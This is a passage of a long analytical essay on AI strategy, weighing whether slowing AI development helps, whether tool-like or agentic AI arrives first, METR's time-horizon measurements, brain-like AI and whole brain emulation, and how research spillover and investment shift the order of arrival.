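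Amodei would protect that lead with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and with stronger measures against model theft. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, argues that slowing down is in tension with trying to extend the American lead, and cites a preprint that models a race between two players. Depending on the stakes, both players pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints. In the model, the follower stops sprinting if it comes to see catastrophe as worse, but not if its chip supply is cut. If that is right, sharing evidence about incidents could matter more than export controls. Tegmark's plan needs the same change of mind, because neither government will restrain itself out of self-interest unless it believes the race is suicidal.

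So far the US and Chinese governments mostly talk about AI as if it were an ordinary race. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The two governments have nonetheless set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

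Even willing governments would have trouble checking each other's compliance. Amodei's model for a limit on self-improvement is SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but as The New Indian Express points out, a data center training its own successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all. Embedded evaluators would help with companies that let them in, which is a reason to start with them, but the same method could work between countries only if governments admitted foreign inspectors.

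### Overhangs that build up during a slowdown

A slowdown may also leave unused capability for later agents to draw on. With the inputs of the worked example, delaying agents alone is still worthwhile unless each year of waiting makes an agents-first outcome at least 2.3 points worse, after counting the safety research done in that year. Delaying everything does not change which architecture arrives first, so a much smaller yearly loss, anything above 0.3 points, makes it harmful.

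However, holding back only agents is also the policy that would build up the most unused planning skill. A planning overhang seems unlikely at present because current agents use each improvement in language models almost as soon as it appears. Under a successful ban on agents, tools would keep getting better at planning for a decade or two, and the first agent after the ban, or the first illegal one, could use all of that skill.

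Slowing everything avoids most of that, since the planners improve more slowly too. It can still leave a hardware overhang if companies keep buying chips while they wait, unless the slowdown works by limiting compute. Rodriguez notes that people could keep using and studying today's models, which she thinks they have barely begun to exploit. If the slowdown still allowed people to build agents from those models, they would use up some of the overhang while the models were comparatively weak.

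## Which kind is arriving first, and whether tools stay tools

The worked example set p, the chance that tools reach general capability first, at 40%. That figure was invented, and there are good reasons to think it is too high for the kind of AI that companies now build. Gwern's essay on tool AIs gives two. Buyers want agents because agents save them time, and an AI that can choose its own actions learns and computes better.

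### Why tools lose their users

The economic argument starts from the time a person takes to check an AI's work. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that as some steps of a process get faster, the slowest remaining step limits the speed of the whole. If a person approves every trade a program proposes, and approval takes half the total time, then speeding up the program can never make the whole process more than twice as fast.

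The person also accounts for a larger share of the total time as the program improves. At the start, the person takes half the time, so removing them would double the speed. Once the program does its half ten times faster, removing the person would make the whole process 11 times faster.

Gwern's most telling example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players left most of the play to the programs and picked among their suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided who won.

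Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to remain. That seems right for work like programming, where speed matters and people can usually undo a mistake. It is less convincing where someone has to take legal responsibility for the result.

### Why choosing helps an AI learn

The technical argument is that a system learns more from data it chooses. Suppose a learner has to find a cutoff on a scale of 1,000 steps. It needs on the order of 1,000 randomly chosen examples to find the exact step, but only about ten if it can ask about the midpoint of the remaining range each time.

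Choosing its own actions helps a system even more when success is rare. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably include no successful grips, so a system trained only on those movements could not learn to grip. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict human moves. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that were not in the human games it had learned from.

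Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act and simply answer the question, so it can do whatever a tool can. (This assumes it has enough data to learn when acting is pointless.)

Many of Gwern's examples show less than this. One is attention, which lets a neural network focus on the relevant parts of its input. Today's language models depend on it, including those that only answer questions, and nobody would call them agents for that reason. Critics of the essay made a similar point about systems that pick their own training examples, which they considered very far from autonomous and not especially dangerous. The argument shows that developers will build a lot of choosing into AI, but not that the finished system has to act in the world, except where acting is the only way to get the data, as with the robot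 arm.

The proof also doesn't settle p, because it is about which kind is better rather than which comes first. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train. So tools might arrive first and be overtaken later, as roughly happened with language models.

### Drexler's alternative

The best-known opposing view comes from the engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He thought discussions of superintelligence had borrowed an idealized model of human decision-makers and so imagined AI as a single mind pursuing goals. In his alternative, general capability comes from a growing collection of services that together can do any task people want done. *Comprehensive AI services*, a short introduction to the idea, describes agency as one optional capability among others. AI would not need agents to advance, though companies would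 still build them for customers who wanted them.

Drexler could therefore accept much of what Gwern says about the benefits of agency and still expect narrow tools to make up most of the market, because a firm that needs a contract translated, for example, gains nothing from a translation system that can also make its own plans.

One objection is that services suit the productive economy better than a person who wants more money. That person would pay a great deal for a general agent that could earn it without supervision. Even if services covered nearly all demand, the remaining demand might be enough to get such an agent built, and p depends on whether anybody builds one in time.

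Supporters of the services model think it fits current AI quite well, although language models look nothing like what they expected. A single language model now translates, writes programs and drafts contracts, but companies sell it in products limited to particular tasks. A coding agent that fixes one bug and then stops is both a service in Drexler's sense and agentic AI.

Two forecasters could agree about every product on the market and still assign very different values to p. One who reserves the word "agent" for systems with open-ended goals might put p at 80%, while one who also counts the coding agent as an agent might put it at 10%. The first forecaster would have to use a lower V_T, because that forecaster's "tools" would include systems that can delete files and break into other companies' computers.

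### How far the agents have got

The leading AI companies now use agents built on language models for much of their own research. The usual measure of what these agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take over the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form,

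> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's "time horizon", and b describes how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these horizons:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
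| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

A 12-hour horizon does not mean people can leave the model alone for 12 hours. If b were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks up to three hours long, and 99% of the time only on tasks up to seven minutes long.

The latest figures are also very uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) were eight hours or longer. The table implies that the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. Replacing the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 with 66 hours gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, and replacing it with 5 hours gives 5.6 months. Growth is fast in any case, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether it has sped up recently.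 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He complains, among other things, that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. If those people were all three times too slow, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. If the error instead grew with task length, the doubling time would be wrong too. This could well have happened, because Cotra says METR often had to guess the human times for long tasks.

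Witkin also repeats METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, and few punish mistakes or require the careful use of a limited resource. All of these differences probably make the tasks easier for AI than ordinary work.

In November, METR tried to correct some of this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker where the work needs judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical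 arguments.

### Agents at work inside the companies

AI agents look less capable in real use than on METR's benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of AI. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's allowance for vague instructions and broken software. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

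Some of this gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the project may finish a task up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. Performance on real work would reach the benchmark's present level in about 20 months if it doubled every four months, or in five years if it doubled once a year. Naam thinks real work is on the slower path, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much less between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Five months of data from one company is limited evidence, but it is the only such series anyone has published in detail.

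The evidence from Anthropic is more favorable to language models. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. Its best guess, as Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi takes the report to mean that, on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. But Anthropic had METR remove the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, along with most of the evidence METR found most convincing, so outsiders can't check the analysis that matters most for this conclusion.

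An earlier METR test found much smaller contributions. In July, The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* described how six models tried to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made very fast. People had spent roughly $2,500 on each further 1% of speed. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. The agents were cheaper than people only for small improvements costing at most about $3,300. Anthropic's newest internal models are stronger than any of the six, which may explain part of the difference.

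### What the lead settles

So tools are unlikely to reach general capability well before agents if both run on language models, since a short loop of code can turn a tool into an agent. One commenter on *AGI isn't just a technology* recalls that a few weeks after OpenAI offered access to a language model in June 2020, someone connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it autonomous.

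The post adds a reason to expect such conversions. Setting subgoals makes it easier to break up a hard problem and work backward from the solution, so even people who only want better answers will be tempted to build systems that do this. Another commenter objected that language models show no wish to change the world, but a system can carry out a plan without having any wishes.

Some researchers expect agents to be the better way to build general capability as well as the better product. In the position paper *Agentic AI Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, Liao, Li and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that systems of cooperating agents generalize better and more efficiently than a single model that keeps getting larger.

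Language-model agents are ahead, but they can't yet design a useful evaluation, and something else could still reach general capability first. A tool-like system could do so if it came from a separate line of work, such as Bengio's Scientist AI, or if governments held agents back. A more dangerous kind of agent could also get there first.

### The case for brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, is one of several researchers who think language models will stop short of general capability but AI that learns the way the brain does will reach it. On this view, language models get most of their power from imitating what people have written. Imitation, they argue, quickly brings the models to roughly the level of existing human knowledge and then stops helping, since people did not invent farming and rockets by imitation.

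The human cortex supposedly shows that a better method exists. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a genome of some 25,000 genes, most of which do other work. So the method might be fairly simple and might run on very little hardware, perhaps a single graphics card. Once it was discovered, getting from the first impressive demonstration to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of further research, which could be done in two years or in almost no time.

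If this is right, today's products are poor evidence about arrival order. Brain-like AI would look irrelevant until shortly before it won.

The main objection is that a new approach would arrive in pieces. Developers would have a weaker version before the complete method, and they would combine it with language models wherever it helped. The new approach would then look like a continuation of the existing trend, and the first generally capable system might be a mixture of both. Deep learning developed in much this way, through many small improvements.

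Supporters reply that inventions sometimes come much later than they could have. Suitcases went without wheels for a long time, and nobody published an important algorithm for reasoning with probabilities until 1982, though the computers of the 1960s could have run it. Supporters also argue that if each of the brain's advantages is easy to copy, the need to copy them won't slow the new approach for long. Critics answer that thousands of small difficulties can slow progress even if none is large. Some also doubt the hardware estimate, since the brain has about 100 trillion connections and storing even one byte for each would take far more memory than a graphics card has.

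The gradual story seems more likely, because most profitable technologies have developed gradually. The sudden story can still matter, though, because its supporters also expect brain-like AI to be much harder to make safe.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander answers people who think AI is no urgent concern because it still needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a years will probably last about a years more. A common version of the rule puts the chance that the wait ends within t years at t/(a + t). Language models are about nine years old and modern deep learning about 16, which gives these chances of an equally important advance:

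| Within | As important as language models | As important as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |

Alexander thinks the advance may well come sooner than the rule implies, because there are now far more AI researchers and AI will increasingly help them. He also doubts that the advance would take long to exploit. ChatGPT came five years after the invention of the transformer, the design behind language models, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they already have the computers now.

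The rule is crude because it relies on a single past interval each time. Finding a new approach is also only the first step toward general capability. LeCun, who is working on an alternative to language models, said in 2024 that his research plan would take at least a decade and probably much longer.

Alexander also argues that companies have little reason to bet on new approaches while language models keep improving. If progress stalls, they will try the proposals they already have until one works, and progress will continue from about where it stopped. He concludes that people can forecast AI by extending the current trend even if language models never reach general capability.

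Extending the trend may predict the date, but p concerns which kind of system arrives first. If a brain-like system takes the lead in 2031 and progress stays exactly on trend, a forecaster who extended the line will get the year right but may still be wrong about how dangerous the system is.

### Stating the forecast in conditional form

A forecast like "50% by 2029" leaves out which kind of AI arrives first. One speaker in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* puts the chance of self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at about 50%, while the other complains that he can't get people to explain the reasoning behind such numbers. Conditional probabilities help because a forecaster who gives them has to state what each judgment depends on.

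One way to do this is to start with whether language models stall, meaning that their progress slows sharply for several years before they reach general capability. They could still get there first after a stall, if nothing else overtook them. These numbers are invented:

| First to general capability | If language models stall (40%) | If they don't (60%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents built on language models | 20% | 90% | 62% |
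| Brain-like AI | 60% | 5% | 27% |
| Tool-like AI | 20% | 5% | 11% |

The overall chance that brain-like AI wins is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 5% = 27%. Someone who is 60% sure that it would win after a stall might carelessly report 60% as the overall chance.

The table also shows how evidence should change these estimates. The leading products in 2026 would be agents whether or not language models were about to stall, so the success of agents should barely change the 40% chance of a stall. The models' failure at tasks that need judgment is more informative. If that failure is twice as likely if a stall is coming as if one isn't, the odds of a stall rise from 40:60 to 80:60, or 57%. The chance for brain-like AI then rises from 27% to 36%, and the chance for agents built on language models falls from 62% to 50%. Evidence that AI is doubling the pace of research at Anthropic would lower the chance of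 a stall.

### Even odds in theory, none in practice

Many people who work on AI safety readily agree, when asked directly, that something other than a language model could arrive first, but they answer every other question about the future as if a language model will. Someone who gives another architecture even odds of arriving first shouldn't have a research program, a regulatory plan and a funding strategy that all fail if it does.

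Byrnes describes this kind of mistake as Pascal's wager in reverse, where people don't prepare for a danger because there is a slight chance that it isn't real.

Forgetting about brain-like AI can change whether a speed-up looks worthwhile. In the worked example, where agents were the only rivals to tools, bringing tools forward by a year was worth 0.94 points without spillover. A funder who made this mistake would count that full gain. Suppose instead that the funder gives brain-like AI even odds of coming first, and that the speed-up makes no difference if it does. The expected gain is then 0.47 points. If the work on tools also brought brain-like AI forward, and each lost year of preparation took away 2 points when brain-like AI came first, losing about half a year would cancel the gain.

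People who expect brain-like AI can make the same mistake in the other direction, though Byrnes doesn't seem to. In *Can you expand your argument why LLM will not reach AGI?*, he writes that he is "not that confident" and calls it very reasonable to prepare for language models that reach AGI. He would rather not draw people away from that work, since so few are doing it.

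## How far work on one kind brings the other forward

The gain from speeding up tools depends heavily on spillover, which is hard to measure. People have argued about spillover most thoroughly for whole brain emulation, where the same problem arises. Emulation is supposedly safer than neuromorphic AI, which is only loosely based on the brain, but research on emulation also helps people build neuromorphic AI. Even if emulation comes first, a more powerful kind of AI may follow.

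### Bostrom's doubts about emulation

In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicted that researchers would produce a crude emulation with a distorted, only partly human mind before they could copy a person faithfully. He thought their work would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" even before they produced the crude emulation. This seems likely, because a neuromorphic system needs only some of the brain's working principles, while an emulation needs nearly all the details that matter in a particular brain.

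Eth explains why Bostrom's 2014 book ranks neuromorphic AI as the least safe kind. The brain's design is messy, so a system based on it would be harder to align than one that programmers design from scratch. An emulation would be at least as messy, but it would also have the compassion and other values of the person it copies, whereas a neuromorphic system could be messy and lack that compassion. Safety plotted against similarity to the brain therefore forms a J-shaped curve, which dips for systems that are somewhat brain-like and rises steeply for a full copy.

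Bostrom's other doubt is about the second transition. The brain's architecture limits how far anyone can improve an emulation, so AI designed from scratch will probably become more powerful. People will have to face its arrival even if emulation comes first. If AI designed from scratch comes first and goes well, people can develop emulation afterward at little risk.

Developing emulation first could make up for the extra transition if it made the later transition to AI safe enough. *Superintelligence 27* lists Bostrom's reasons for hope and his reservations about each. We understand human minds better than artificial ones, but we don't know how a modified emulation would behave. Emulations might inherit human values, but preserving those values could require a more accurate copy than doing paid work does, and human values are not always admirable. Progress beyond human level might be slower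 and easier to control, but slower progress also makes it more likely that several rival groups will develop powerful systems.

Bostrom thought the case for promoting emulation was stronger for people who doubt that unaided humans can learn to control AI, and for those who expect emulation and AI to arrive close together.

### Would emulations handle the second transition better?

Eth expects the first transition to be fairly safe, because the brain tolerates small errors and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies. He also points out that none of the billions of beings with human-level intelligence has managed to take over the world.

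For the second transition, Eth relies partly on the economist Robin Hanson's predictions about a society of emulations. Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. He also sees weak evidence that they would be better at coordinating and preparing for disasters. Eth adds that fast-thinking emulations could design AI from scratch sooner in calendar time, so they would have less reason to resort to neuromorphic AI, a dangerous shortcut.

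A lot depends on how fast emulations think. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that they might typically run about 1,000 times faster than people, doing a year's thinking in under nine hours. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* puts the limit for early emulations at about five times human speed, so a year's thinking would take more than two months. Each emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Later emulations might be much cheaper, but a quick second transition would have to rely on the early ones.

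The same memo disputes that early emulations would be trustworthy. Common drugs and small genetic differences noticeably change how people learn and feel, so a slightly wrong model of how neurons change over time could produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane". Researchers would also have put far more effort into testing AI systems than into testing emulations. I think these points seriously weaken Eth's reply, though they don't affect his argument about which technologies to speed up.

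### Neural probes and close races

All three routes need computing hardware. AI designed from scratch also needs AI research, while neuromorphic AI and emulation need neuroscience. Eth looked for a technology that emulation needs much more than neuromorphic AI does, and chose nanoscale neural probes, which are not yet developed but would record activity inside a living brain at the scale of a cell's parts.

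Eth thinks emulation will need the probes because so much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and at the synapses, the junctions between them. Electron microscopes can show that structure only in dead tissue, and MRI scanners, which work on living brains, are far too coarse. He very much doubts Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that automated microscopes and laboratory experiments on neurons might be enough. The builders of neuromorphic AI may not need the probes, because they can invent their own methods where they don't understand the brain.

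Unfortunately, the probes would also help neuromorphic AI overtake AI designed from scratch. Eth replies that an intervention changes the order of arrival most when two technologies would otherwise arrive at about the same time. Emulation and neuromorphic AI share so much technology that they would probably arrive close together, while AI designed from scratch could arrive decades before or after them. The probes might therefore make emulation come first in many futures where neuromorphic AI otherwise would have, but make neuromorphic AI overtake AI designed from scratch in only a few.

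We can check this with invented numbers. Suppose AI designed from scratch is expected to arrive ten years before the first brain-based system, with a standard deviation of ten years. The probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by one year, emulation by two, and the first brain-based system by one. The probability of a good outcome is again 90% for emulation, 75% for AI designed from scratch and 50% for neuromorphic AI. In the table, we assume the race between the two brain-based routes is independent of the race with AI designed from scratch.

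| Race between the brain-based routes | Neuromorphic AI first | Emulation first | Change in chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close: emulation 1 year behind, standard deviation 2 | 11.0% → 9.2% | 4.9% → 9.2% | +1.1 points |
| Distant: emulation 10 years behind, standard deviation 5 | 15.5% → 17.7% | 0.4% → 0.7% | −0.5 points |

Leaving aside lost preparation, the same probes help if emulation is nearly level with neuromorphic AI and do harm if it is far behind, so Eth's argument works only in the first case. It now looks doubtful that emulation is that close. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* says the first human emulation could be 20 to 50 years away, quoting an optimistic projection of the late 2040s, and expects generally capable AI within 5 to 10 years.

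### When a project only half succeeds

Eth compares routes by when each would be completed, while *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* (2026) considers what the research would produce before then. The paper argues that a true emulation would be well worth its risks, since it would be a human mind that could improve itself and perhaps protect everyone from dangerous AI. But researchers would first learn to emulate *parts* of the brain's workings, and AI developers could use what they learned. The paper estimates that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that a project that makes serious progress will most likely end in that range.

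The argument depends on some parts of the brain being much harder to copy than others. A team might copy the fast electrical signals long before it understands the slow chemical changes behind learning. It could train a neural network to replace the missing part, but many networks might do that part's job without doing it as a human brain does. The result could behave like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually become less human. The team would also have shown AI developers how to turn a partial emulation into a more capable system.

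Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project has a 5% chance of full success, a 35% chance of partial success, and a 60% chance of producing nothing useful. Full success also passes through the partial stage, so the dangerous knowledge comes out 40% of the time. To offset the expected harm, a finished emulation would have to do eight times as much good as that knowledge does harm. If secrecy prevented half of the leaks, four times as much would be enough.

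The author doubts that secrecy could work that well over a project of many years, because people change jobs and just knowing that something is possible helps others do it. The author also expects a team to fail if it instead tries to copy the brain without understanding any of it, because every proposal for making emulation easier involves understanding some of the brain's parts.

Neuroscience seems to have contributed little to AI so far. The author attributes this to how little of the brain neuroscientists have managed to copy, and predicts that this will change as they get closer. Companies are already looking for ideas in neuroscience. One of them, Flourish, reportedly has $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants data that would help in "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain.

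### Exceptions and replies

The author says the conclusion could be wrong in several cases. Emulation might be easy enough to achieve in almost a single step. A copy of the brain's electrical activity alone might be useful, though the author expects it to be about as useful as a language model. And if Flourish or a similar group had already found the brain's dangerous algorithms but hadn't yet built a dangerous AI, an emulation project would have little left to leak, so it might be worth racing to finish one.

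Mapping the brain's wiring is another possible exception. A commenter who supports it agrees that an organization aiming at full emulation would probably do harm, but thinks each project should be judged by what it would teach people. The cortex appears to run one fairly uniform learning algorithm. That algorithm is the dangerous part, and tens of thousands of papers already describe it. A wiring map would add little because it shows the cortex at one moment rather than how it learns.

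The map would reveal more about the regions behind innate drives such as compassion, which matter for giving an AI good motives. These regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Researchers carefully describe only about ten a year, so describing 3,000 would take 300 years.

The commenter also suggests asking whether a finding is necessary for building general AI, a test that applies well beyond neuroscience. Publishing a necessary finding early for the sake of safety gains little, because somebody will discover it before general AI arrives anyway. But if the finding isn't necessary, it may not be discovered in time unless people who care about safety fund the research.

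The author finds this only slightly persuasive. Many people have said they were accepting a small speed-up in exchange for a large gain in safety, and the results have mostly been bad. A funder who can't tell the good projects from the bad ones may do better to fund neither. The commenter calls this an overreaction and would treat a speed-up as a large but finite harm. Most of their disagreement seems to be about how much delay is worth, so a better estimate of spillover would settle only part of it.

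Another commenter thinks leaks hardly matter, because AI companies make progress easily without neuroscience. The author has a good answer. People want an emulation because it would have some valuable ability that AI lacks. If so, the project must put that ability into a computer, and others could then copy it. A ban on AI research wouldn't solve the problem either, since emulation research would be a way around the ban.

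The same commenter suggests starting with fruit flies and mice. But an AI company could take an emulated mouse cortex, enlarge it and train it further. The commenter replies that even a superintelligent chimpanzee would probably be better aligned than a scaled-up language model. The author points out that the company's training might not preserve the chimpanzee's motives.

A rough estimate suggests that spillover from a typical investment is small. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* calculates that spending $100 million before general capability arrives would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months and AI by about a day, a spillover of roughly 11%. Even this may be too much for a route as far behind as emulation, since the limit in the earlier table is only about 8% for a route ten years behind. The estimate averages over many projects that would achieve little,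 so it doesn't contradict the claim that a *successful* project would have a large spillover.

### One base model, two products

Tools and agents have more in common than emulation and neuromorphic AI do. Developers can fine-tune the same base model into a tool that answers questions or an agent that carries out long tasks, so their work on the base model can help both.

How much earlier better base models would bring generally capable agents depends on whether base models or agent training is the bottleneck. Suppose base models would be good enough for such agents in 2030, but agent training wouldn't be until 2032. If base models were ready in 2029 instead, agents would still arrive in 2032. If the dates were reversed, getting base models a year earlier would bring agents a year earlier too. In practice, a better base model can partly make up for worse training, so the gain from a one-year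 speedup is probably between zero and one year.

Agents seem to have been limited mostly by their models, including how those models were trained to act as agents. People were already running language models in a loop of code in 2020, but agents still barely worked in 2023, so the lack of a loop wasn't what held them back. This history doesn't show how much of the later improvement came from better base models, because developers also improved agent training over the same years.

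In 2026, draganover found a link between base models and what their fine-tuned versions can do without written reasoning, which suggests that much ability carries over. But if skills like T1's long command-line sessions (also 2026) come mainly from reinforcement learning, work on a question-answering tool would speed up the development of agents less. Neither finding shows how much of an agent's ability comes from its base model.

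The commenter's test also applies here. Better agents require a better base model, so agent builders would produce one anyway, and a grant for it does little to put tools ahead. LawZero's method for separating facts from claims is more promising because agent builders can probably do without it, though they might still use it if it made their agents more accurate.

Converting tools into agents is a bigger problem once the tools have general capability. If anyone can do it with a few weeks' work, agents arrive a few weeks after tools in every future where tools come first. In those futures, bringing tools forward by a year also brings agents forward by a year, and people would have only weeks, rather than years, to use the tools to prepare for agents.

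### AI that speeds up AI research

A tool can bring agents forward even if the two share no technology, because the people who build agents can use it in their research. Suppose that a tool makes research m times as fast once it arrives. Having it a year earlier gives agent builders an extra m − 1 years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace. They would otherwise have made that progress at the new pace, so agents arrive sooner by

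> (m − 1) / m years

For example, suppose that in 2027 generally capable agents are six years away at that year's pace of research. If a tool that makes research 1.8 times as fast arrives in 2030, agents arrive after about 4.7 years. If the tool arrives in 2029, they arrive after about 4.2 years. Getting the tool one year earlier brings agents forward by 0.44 years, a spillover of 44%.

The figure of 1.8 comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR attributes 80% of the company's twofold speed-up to Anthropic's own AI, and the figure counts only that share. METR's range for the whole speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, which gives a spillover of 19% to 62% when the same share is counted. The worked example broke even at about 40%, which is within that range, so we can't tell from this evidence whether speeding up tools would help or harm.

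The range should be wider. Anthropic already used AI a year earlier, so the full effect of AI assistance could be greater than METR's comparison implies. But much of that assistance comes from agents, and a system that only answered questions might help less. In METR's July test, AI barely sped up a small model's training, which is a reason to expect less from AI on problems people have already worked on heavily. Both results concern AI well short of general capability, so they don't measure how much a generally capable tool would help.

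Spillover of this kind may do less harm than the same amount from a shared base model. If the tool speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up work on agents, researchers will have done just as much safety work when agents arrive. But they will have had less calendar time, which matters for things like passing laws and training inspectors. If the tool makes safety research only 1.4 times as fast in the example, having it a year earlier means about 0.2 years less safety work gets done before agents arrive, again measured at the old pace. Safety research may well speed up less than work on agents if it depends more on judgment, where current models are weak.

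Putting these considerations together gives some very rough guesses for work on tools:

| Way of speeding up tools | Spillover to agents | Main reason it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training a better base model | 70–100% | Agents may be waiting for better agent training instead |
| Training an existing model to answer more accurately | 30–80% | Agents may gain little from skills they don't use on long tasks |
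| Developing a separate design, such as Scientist AI | 10–60% | People may quickly turn it into an agent |

A funder could narrow the middle range by funding an experiment in which researchers take two copies of the same base model, give only one of them extra training in answering questions, and then put both through identical agent training. If the extra training improved performance on long tasks as much as it improved answers, spillover would be close to the top of the range. This experiment would measure only the technical part of the spillover. Measuring how much the tool helps people do research would require a separate trial in which only some teams of agent builders had the tool.

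## What investment, publication and compute each change

The spillover from tools to agents depends partly on what a funder pays for. A grant to a small team with its own design may help hardly anyone else, while the same money spent on chips helps whoever uses the chips next. To compare investment, publication and compute, we need to know which architectures each one speeds up, who else can use what it produces, and how much of the speed-up is later lost.

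Losing part of a speed-up later does not by itself turn a bad speed-up into a good one. Suppose a grant initially speeds up tools by a year, with a spillover of one half to agents, but half of the speed-up later disappears because the grant used up easy improvements. Tools then arrive six months early and agents three months early. In the worked example, the net loss is 0.10 points instead of 0.19, because the smaller speed-up reduces both the gain from the changed order and the loss of preparation.

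The answer changes if time later is worth more than time now, as supporters of early agents believe. If the half-year that people regain counts double, they lose no preparation on balance, and the grant gains about 0.29 points.

### Investment

Money for scaling pays for chips, data centers and people who train larger language models. Developers can turn those models into tools or agents, so the spillover between routes is large. Money for one kind of system, such as the funds Canada and Germany promised LawZero, mostly pays people to develop a particular design. It speeds up other routes only if the design is useful to them, or if the team's chip orders help pay for better hardware.

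Spending on scaling speeds up AI progress now, but slower growth later offsets part of the speedup. If AI companies buy every available chip this year, they can train much bigger models next year. They then have to wait for the next increase until TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips, produces more. The increase after that requires new factories.

Supporters of early agents therefore think the world would be safer if somebody had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, on a larger number of worse computers. Nobody could then have multiplied the spending so easily, and AI would already have been using much of the world's computing hardware, so later progress would have been slower and easier to regulate.

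They were less positive about extra investment in 2023, which they thought did harm on balance. By then society was putting much more effort into understanding AI, and companies were already on course to scale up quickly by another factor of 100,000.

Some people expect early progress to speed up later progress by attracting more money, while others expect slower progress later to offset some of the early gain. Both effects are probably real. The first should matter more while investors can still multiply their spending, and the second should matter more once chips or factories run short.

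An extra million dollars from a foundation will hardly affect scaling, because companies that want to scale already have more money than they can quickly spend on chips and trained researchers. The same million should have a much larger effect, good or bad, on a neglected architecture.

### A funder surveys the field

Grants for measuring AI are harder to classify because they don't pay for a better system, but the benchmarks they fund can show investors what AI is good for and give developers a target. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, November 2023) announced that the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to fund research on what language models can do in the real world. One request was for tests of agents and the other for wider studies of the models' effects.

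The funder expected this work to bring superhuman AI forward, but thought the benefits were larger. Before going ahead, it asked 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on AI risk for several years whether they agreed. Thirty replied:

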